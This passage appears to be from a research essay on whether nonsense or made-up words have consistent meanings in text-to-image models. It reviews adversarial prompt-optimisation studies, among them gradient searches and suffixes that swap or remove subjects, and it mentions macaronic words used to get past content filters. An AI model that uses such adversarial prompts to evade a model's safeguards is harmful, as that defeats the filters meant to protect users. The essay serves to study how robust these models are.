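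Tests on language models suggest the opposite. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used optimised gibberish to make models produce a chosen text. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of the successful prompts, and rearranging at least four tokens broke over 95%. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested whether such prompts depend only on a few related words, with the rest as filler, and found that they don't. Replacing a single token generally affected optimised prompts more than natural ones, even though many tokens in the optimised prompts looked garbled.

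These results may not carry over to pictures. A language model has to produce one exact text, so a small disturbance can count as a complete failure, whereas a picture of a campfire is still recognisable if the stars disappear. Word order could also play a different role. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) found that the position of the last token was especially important for language models, which continue the text from that point, but CLIP summarises the whole prompt at an end marker.

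Image prompts would be easy to test directly by deleting each token in turn, generating 20 pictures each time, and counting how many still show the subject. The test could then be repeated with the tokens in random order. Deleting "campfire" should lower the count much more than deleting a piece of gibberish. If it doesn't, the recognisable words give a misleading impression of how the prompt works.

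### When the target is a kind of person

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) looked for neutral-sounding prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw mostly men, mostly women, or mostly people of one race. Its own method uses a language model to write the prompts. For comparison, the researchers adapted PEZ, a gradient-based search, to add tokens near the end of a fixed opening. A classifier scored the image generator's internal activity after a single denoising step, which limits the computation needed for the gradient.

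PEZ mostly found prompts that revealed the target. When the target was a gender, 93% to 100% of its prompts did so, for instance through a gendered word, a pronoun or a name. This was true of the original model and of two versions that other researchers had altered to reduce bias. The prompts' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, was also 17 to 26 times as high as that of the new method's prompts.

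One of the PEZ prompts was "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". "Nurse" is a job with a strong gender stereotype, and many nurses come from the Indian state of Kerala. But "matplotlib" is a programming library for drawing charts and "tbody" is a piece of web-page code, so neither has an obvious link to gender.

When the target was a race, fewer prompts revealed it (4% to 45%), but the others often didn't work. After Plitsis and colleagues removed the revealing prompts, the remaining PEZ prompts meant to produce Black people did so in 4% of the original model's pictures, compared with 10% for ordinary prompts about occupations. In one of the altered versions of the model, PEZ prompts did better than the ordinary ones, at 57% against 40%. So gradient search can sometimes find indirect prompts, but it tends to find a direct word first when one is available.

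### Searching for strings near "bird"

PEZ can also take a text as its target instead of a picture, so it can search for strings that lie as close to "bird" as Daras and Dimakis supposed their phrase to be. Wen and colleagues used text targets to shorten long prompts, with the loss 1 − cos(f(target), f(P)). Prompts of three or four tokens still gave pictures very similar in concept to those from the original prompts.

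With "a photo of a bird" as the target, an unrestricted search would probably return "bird" or the name of a species. Finding something like "Apoploe" would require banning every token related to birds, as Maus and colleagues did for dogs in their black-box search. Strings that got close to "bird" under such a ban would be the kind of adversarial examples Daras and Dimakis had in mind.

Finding nonsense prompts close to "bird" would not show that "Apoploe" is one of them. There are so many possible prompts that some of the odd ones are very likely to be close. Nobody optimised the bird phrase, but the search would provide a benchmark for it. If the phrase scored nearly as high as the best nonsense from 3,000 rounds of optimisation, chance would be a poor explanation, and shared pieces of bird names would become a more likely one. If it scored far lower, it could still produce birds, since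 guidance can turn a weak association into a definite subject.

### Small changes that remove the subject

Optimisation can also make a subject disappear from the picture. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) started with prompts for 1,000 ImageNet classes and searched for changes that would stop Stable Diffusion from drawing the class. The search had to keep the class name but could replace other words or add new ones. Unlike PEZ, the search used the generated pictures, with a CLIP classifier to check whether they still showed the class.

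Their method gives every word in the vocabulary an adjustable weight w at each position. A formula called Gumbel-Softmax turns the weights into shares:

share of word i = exp((wᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((wⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here g is random noise, which makes the search try different words, and τ is a "temperature". The model receives a blend of word vectors in these proportions, so small changes to the weights have small effects and a gradient exists. Suppose there are only two words, with w + g equal to 1.0 and 0.5. With τ = 1, the blend is 62% the first word and 38% the second. With τ = 0.1, it is over 99% the first word, which is almost the same as choosing that word. Two extra terms in the objective favour fluent text and a meaning close to the original.

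| Original prompt | Change | Success | Similarity to original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ("A photo of" + class) | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Optimised | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long description | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long description | Optimised | 81.2% | 0.84 |

For short prompts, optimisation raised the success rate only 12 percentage points above that of random changes. It seems to have helped much more with long prompts, but the random changes to those prompts were also milder, as the higher text similarity shows. Removing both extra terms from the objective raised the success rate for long prompts to 91.3%, but the similarity fell to 0.37, so the resulting prompts were not much like the originals.

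These rates probably overstate how often the subject disappears. Du and colleagues report no failure rate for the unchanged prompts, and the classifier will have misclassified some of those pictures too. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so a picture of the wrong breed would count as a success even though it still shows a dog. Even if 79.2% is too high, random changes can often disrupt a prompt with a real noun in it, so a made-up word that fails in a new context isn't necessarily meaningless. The comparison with Hilton's tests is loose, because a random change can be much more disruptive than adding "cartoon".

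### Four ways to lose a subject

Du and colleagues sorted the successful changes into four patterns.

Some subjects take shape earlier in the denoising than others. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a prompt about a mountain, the mountain disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers encoded "mountain" and "peafowl" separately and then joined the vectors, which kept the text encoder from mixing the two words. They suggest that the faster subject sets the outline of the picture. They measured different speeds across the 1,000 classes, but they don't report how often speed predicts which of two subjects survives.

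The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather shaped like a salmon. To test whether the similar outlines of the two objects were responsible, the researchers began generating an image with this prompt and switched to "a feather" after the first few steps. The result looked much like the original hybrid. When they switched to "a magician" instead, the result looked nothing like a magician.

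**Double meanings.** Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" replaced the animal with a baseball bat. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 often drew both meanings instead, as it did in 11 of 12 pictures of a bat flying over a baseball stadium. Adding "and a traitor" to "a warthog" produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft, perhaps because "Warthog" is the nickname of an American attack plane.

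**Position.** In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" gave a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still gave clogs. This is weak evidence that position matters, because "footwear" was the only one of the two replaced words that named the object. Changing the order of "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" in a short prompt also changed the pictures.

The warthog example is the closest parallel to the made-up words. Together, "warthog" and "traitor" produced a vehicle, though neither word names one, much as "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" produced aircraft in the black-box search. A combination of ordinary words can therefore produce an unexpected subject.

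Several of the other examples don't really show instability. Someone who asks for a bat and a ball probably wants a baseball bat, and a prompt that mentions a pistol should produce one. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) met this problem when searching for small caption edits that would mislead Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some edits created new words with a different meaning, and the model correctly drew what the new caption described. The paper concluded that such tests should not allow edits that introduce new words. The salmon-shaped feather is still a failure by that standard, because the prompt asked for a salmon and a feather and the model drew neither properly.

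## Do made-up words mean the same thing in different models?

Some made-up words produce the same subject in two models, but others don't. In the best comparison, Millière tried macaronic words, which join pieces of words from several languages, on both DALL-E 2 and the smaller DALL-E mini. Other researchers have measured how much less effective optimised prompts become on a new model. There seem to be no published tests of the best-known made-up words on the image generators of 2025 and 2026.

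### Butterflies, mushrooms and houses

| Made-up word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterfly | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterfly | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Bird | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizard | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | French place | Historic French town | Portraits like those of 17th-century France |

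The agreement on "maripofarterling" is notable because the two models have different architectures, training data and tokenizers.

CLIP may have made DALL-E mini and DALL-E 2 look more alike than they are. DALL-E mini can generate 128 pictures and use CLIP to choose the best 8. If only 7% of the 128 showed butterflies, those nine or so pictures could fill all eight places if CLIP scored them highest. A weak association in DALL-E mini would then look like a strong one, and the agreement would partly reflect CLIP, which DALL-E 2 also uses. Millière doesn't say whether the version in the comparison selected its pictures this way.

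The butterfly word that failed in DALL-E mini has pieces from four languages, while the one that worked has pieces from three. Adding another language evidently doesn't always make a word more robust.

Millière attributes the houses to DALL-E mini responding to the French look of the words. This fits "voiscellpajaraux", which has the French ending "-aux", better than "eidelucertlagarzard", which takes only its last few letters from French. The explanation is also very flexible, since it covers both houses and portraits. If German-looking nonsense produced the same houses, then DALL-E mini would be drawing them for unfamiliar European words in general.

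Millière also noticed that some words worked in DALL-E 2 but failed in DALL-E mini, while the reverse didn't seem to happen. The proposed explanation is that larger models with more training data learn stronger associations between word pieces and subjects in several languages. That is plausible, but choosing words because they worked in DALL-E 2 could produce the same pattern. Suppose each word has a 50% chance of working in each model, independently. Of 40 candidates, about 20 would work in DALL-E 2. If only those were kept, about 10 of them would fail in DALL-E mini, and any words that worked only in DALL-E mini would already have been excluded. Millière doesn't say how the words were selected, but illustrates most of the examples with images from DALL-E 2.

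A fairer test of the effect of model size would compare two versions of the same model. DALL-E mini had a larger version in 2022, so a researcher could run the same list of macaronic words through both and count the successes in each.

### The Crungus in other generators

People who saw Guy Kelly's post about "Crungus" tried the word in other image generators, but nobody seems to have published counts. Fraser writes, without giving a source, that the word produced a consistent creature across models and platforms.

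Fraser's experiment offers a little evidence. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least 5 of the 16 pictures for "crungus" most closely matched another "crungus" picture. The model's training pictures came from a collection released before Kelly's post, so it can't have learned the word from the publicity. But the "crungus" pictures could all have shown something different from Kelly's monster.

The report that the creature disappeared in 2023 with version 2 of Craiyon (DALL-E mini's successor) is also poorly sourced. If true, it counts against the idea that the word's sounds alone suggest a monster, because the sounds were the same in both versions.

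### How much effect do optimised prompts lose?

He, Robey and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, measured transfer directly. They took 100 pictures made with Stable Diffusion, used several methods to find a prompt for each, and gave the prompts to four models. A CLIP model then scored how similar the new pictures were to the originals:

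| Source of the prompts | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL-Turbo | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ (mostly nonsense) | 0.746 | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
| CLIP Interrogator (caption plus style phrases) | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.719 |
| BLIP-2 (ordinary captions) | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| PRISM (written and revised by a language model) | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.741 | 0.767 |

PEZ, the gradient-based search, did better than ordinary captions on both Stable Diffusion models and worse on both DALL-E models. Any prompt should do somewhat worse on DALL-E, because Stable Diffusion made the target pictures. The captions give a rough estimate of this loss. Their scores fell by 0.023 between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 2, while those of the PEZ prompts fell by 0.130. The difference, about 0.11, is probably due to the PEZ prompts themselves. For DALL-E 3, the difference is about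 0.10.

It is hard to tell from a score of 0.616 how much of the effect remains, because CLIP gives even unrelated pictures some similarity. The parts of a PEZ prompt that are real words should transfer most easily. In He and colleagues' examples of painting styles, the prompts included "picasso" and "gogh", which any model trained on captioned art would probably recognise.

A second test used photographs of 30 everyday objects as targets, so Stable Diffusion no longer had the advantage of having made them. The PEZ prompts scored 0.709 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.676 on DALL-E 2 and 0.618 on DALL-E 3. Captions scored 0.706, 0.707 and 0.655 on the same models. The PEZ prompts again lost more than the captions, but the gap was smaller than in the first test, perhaps because every prompt in this test also named the kind of object in plain English.

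Two other comparisons had similar results but don't include transfer scores. *EDITOR* shows pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0 made from prompts by PEZ and a similar method, and these often missed the intended subject. *Visually Guided Decoding* tested prompts made for Stable Diffusion on Midjourney and DALL-E 2, and reports that its own readable prompts worked better there than PEZ's.

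Readable prompts can keep most of their advantage when used with another model. *ConceptMix++* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave DALL-E 3 about 85% of the improvement it got from prompts optimised for DALL-E 3. Prompts optimised for DALL-E 3 transferred less well to other models. Transfer in one direction therefore doesn't guarantee transfer in the other, as Millière's made-up words also suggest.

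### Tokens, captions and encoders

A made-up word can lose its meaning when another tokenizer splits it differently. In the toy tokenizer described earlier, "finowl" becomes "fin" + "owl". Suppose a second model learned its tokens from text in which "now" is common, and its only merges are "n" + "o" and then "no" + "w". It splits the same word into "f" + "i" + "now" + "l", which contains neither animal's token. A real word is less vulnerable because each model learns what its own tokens for that word mean.

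The number of training captions matters too. DALL-E mini was trained on about 15 million captioned images and CLIP on 400 million. At a hypothetical rate of one caption per million, the Spanish word "pájaros" would appear about 15 times in DALL-E mini's training data and 400 times in CLIP's. This difference could explain why DALL-E mini failed to draw birds for "voiscellpajaraux", even if network size made no difference.

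Two models can split text into the same tokens and still interpret it differently. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 split text in the same way, but 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder and 2.1 uses a larger one trained on the public image collection LAION. In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) searched for short suffixes that, when added to a prompt, replace one object in the picture with another. For example, adding "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo" to "A backpack in a forest" was meant to produce a cabin. Suffixes found on either version failed on the other. They point to the different training data, though the encoders' different sizes could also be responsible.

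*Visually Guided Decoding* measured the effect of a similar change. It normally guides its prompts with the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, and the resulting pictures scored 0.735 for similarity to the targets. The score fell to 0.626 with the OpenAI encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.x and to 0.655 with a smaller OpenAI encoder. Without CLIP guidance the score was 0.487, so the mismatched encoders provided only 56% and 68% of the matching encoder's benefit.

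These prompts were readable English, and nonsense prompts might well lose more. But the CLIP model that scored the pictures was also trained on LAION's data, which may have favoured the matching encoder.

If two models use the same type of encoder, that is only a weak reason to expect a made-up word to mean the same thing in both. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both rely on CLIP, yet the PEZ prompts in He and colleagues' first test did worst on DALL-E 2. Each CLIP model has its own accidental associations, whereas nearly all training sets link the word "bird" to pictures of birds.

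### Would Imagen have such words?

Nobody seems to have published an answer to Daras and Dimakis's question about whether Google's Imagen has a hidden vocabulary too.

Imagen's encoder is a version of the language model T5. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that T5, unlike CLIP's text encoder, learned from text alone. With T5, the image generator has to learn which vectors go with which pictures. For Imagen, this rules out the explanation that CLIP's training with images placed the bird phrase near "bird". The phrase could still produce birds if T5 associates its pieces with bird names and the generator has learned to draw birds for similar vectors.

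Evidence from other models suggests that made-up words can work without CLIP as the text encoder. DALL-E mini, whose encoder comes from the language model BART, drew butterflies for "maripofarterling". *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) searched for nonsense strings that push any prompt towards a chosen meaning, and found them for several models with CLIP and for a diffusion model whose encoder is based on the language model BERT. It ran the search separately on each model, so the results don't show that a string found for one model works in another.

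The BERT result is only partly relevant to Imagen. *Padding Tone* (2025) notes that the BERT encoder was trained jointly with the image generator, so it could have learned from pictures. Macaronic words may also depend on how many languages the encoder has seen. A language model trained mainly on English would have few associations for pieces of "uccelli" or "pájaros", but might handle English blends such as "creepooky" well.

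Newer open models make the question easy to test. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders and a T5 encoder, and FLUX.1 has one of each. A researcher could give the made-up word to T5 and an empty prompt to CLIP, generate 50 pictures, and then swap the prompts. If the subject appears only when CLIP receives the word, that would support Daras and Dimakis's conjecture that their phrases exploit CLIP. If the subject appears when only T5 receives the word, Imagen probably has such words too.

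### When a language model rewrites the prompt

In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually as a longer description, before the image model receives it. The language model might copy "Apoploe vesrreaitais" unchanged, treat it as a misspelling, or replace it with a guess such as "an exotic bird". With that guess, the picture would show a bird even if the original phrase meant nothing to the image model. Rewriting could also remove a phrase that did mean something to the image model. A tester therefore has to read the rewritten prompt, and ideally compare the results with images made with rewriting turned off.

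Rewriting also makes the DALL-E 3 scores above harder to interpret. The PEZ prompts did slightly better on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2 in the first test and clearly worse in the second, so there is no consistent sign that rewriting helped or harmed them.

The only report of a hidden vocabulary in DALL-E 3 is an anecdote in a short post by Weaviate, a database company, previewing Daras and Dimakis's paper. The prompt asked for two farmers talking about vegetables "with english subtitles", but the picture contained gibberish. The phrase "cagama gur gerano", used as a prompt, produced a fantasy creature. The post doesn't say how many attempts succeeded or failed, and it reports no tests of comparison strings.

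The follow-up prompt also seems to have come later in the same conversation, so the language model could have used the earlier exchange as context. Even without that context, a fantasy creature is a natural guess for a strange name. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, so the result doesn't support a link between the writing and the original subject.

### Image generators of 2025 and 2026

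Fraser's 2026 experiment used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. Fraser says that "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix" still need testing on other models, and that the effect is unknown in SDXL, Flux and DALL-E 3. *MacPrompt* (2026) uses macaronic words, but for research on getting past content filters.

Like "Crungus", "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is no longer ideal for testing new models, because they may have learned its meaning from what people have written about it since 2022.

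New words made by the same methods would avoid this problem. For example, a researcher could build 50 macaronic words for 50 subjects, fix the list before generating any images, and test it on several current models alongside random strings and the ordinary English nouns. Birds would be a poor subject because Kanada's random letters often produced them too.
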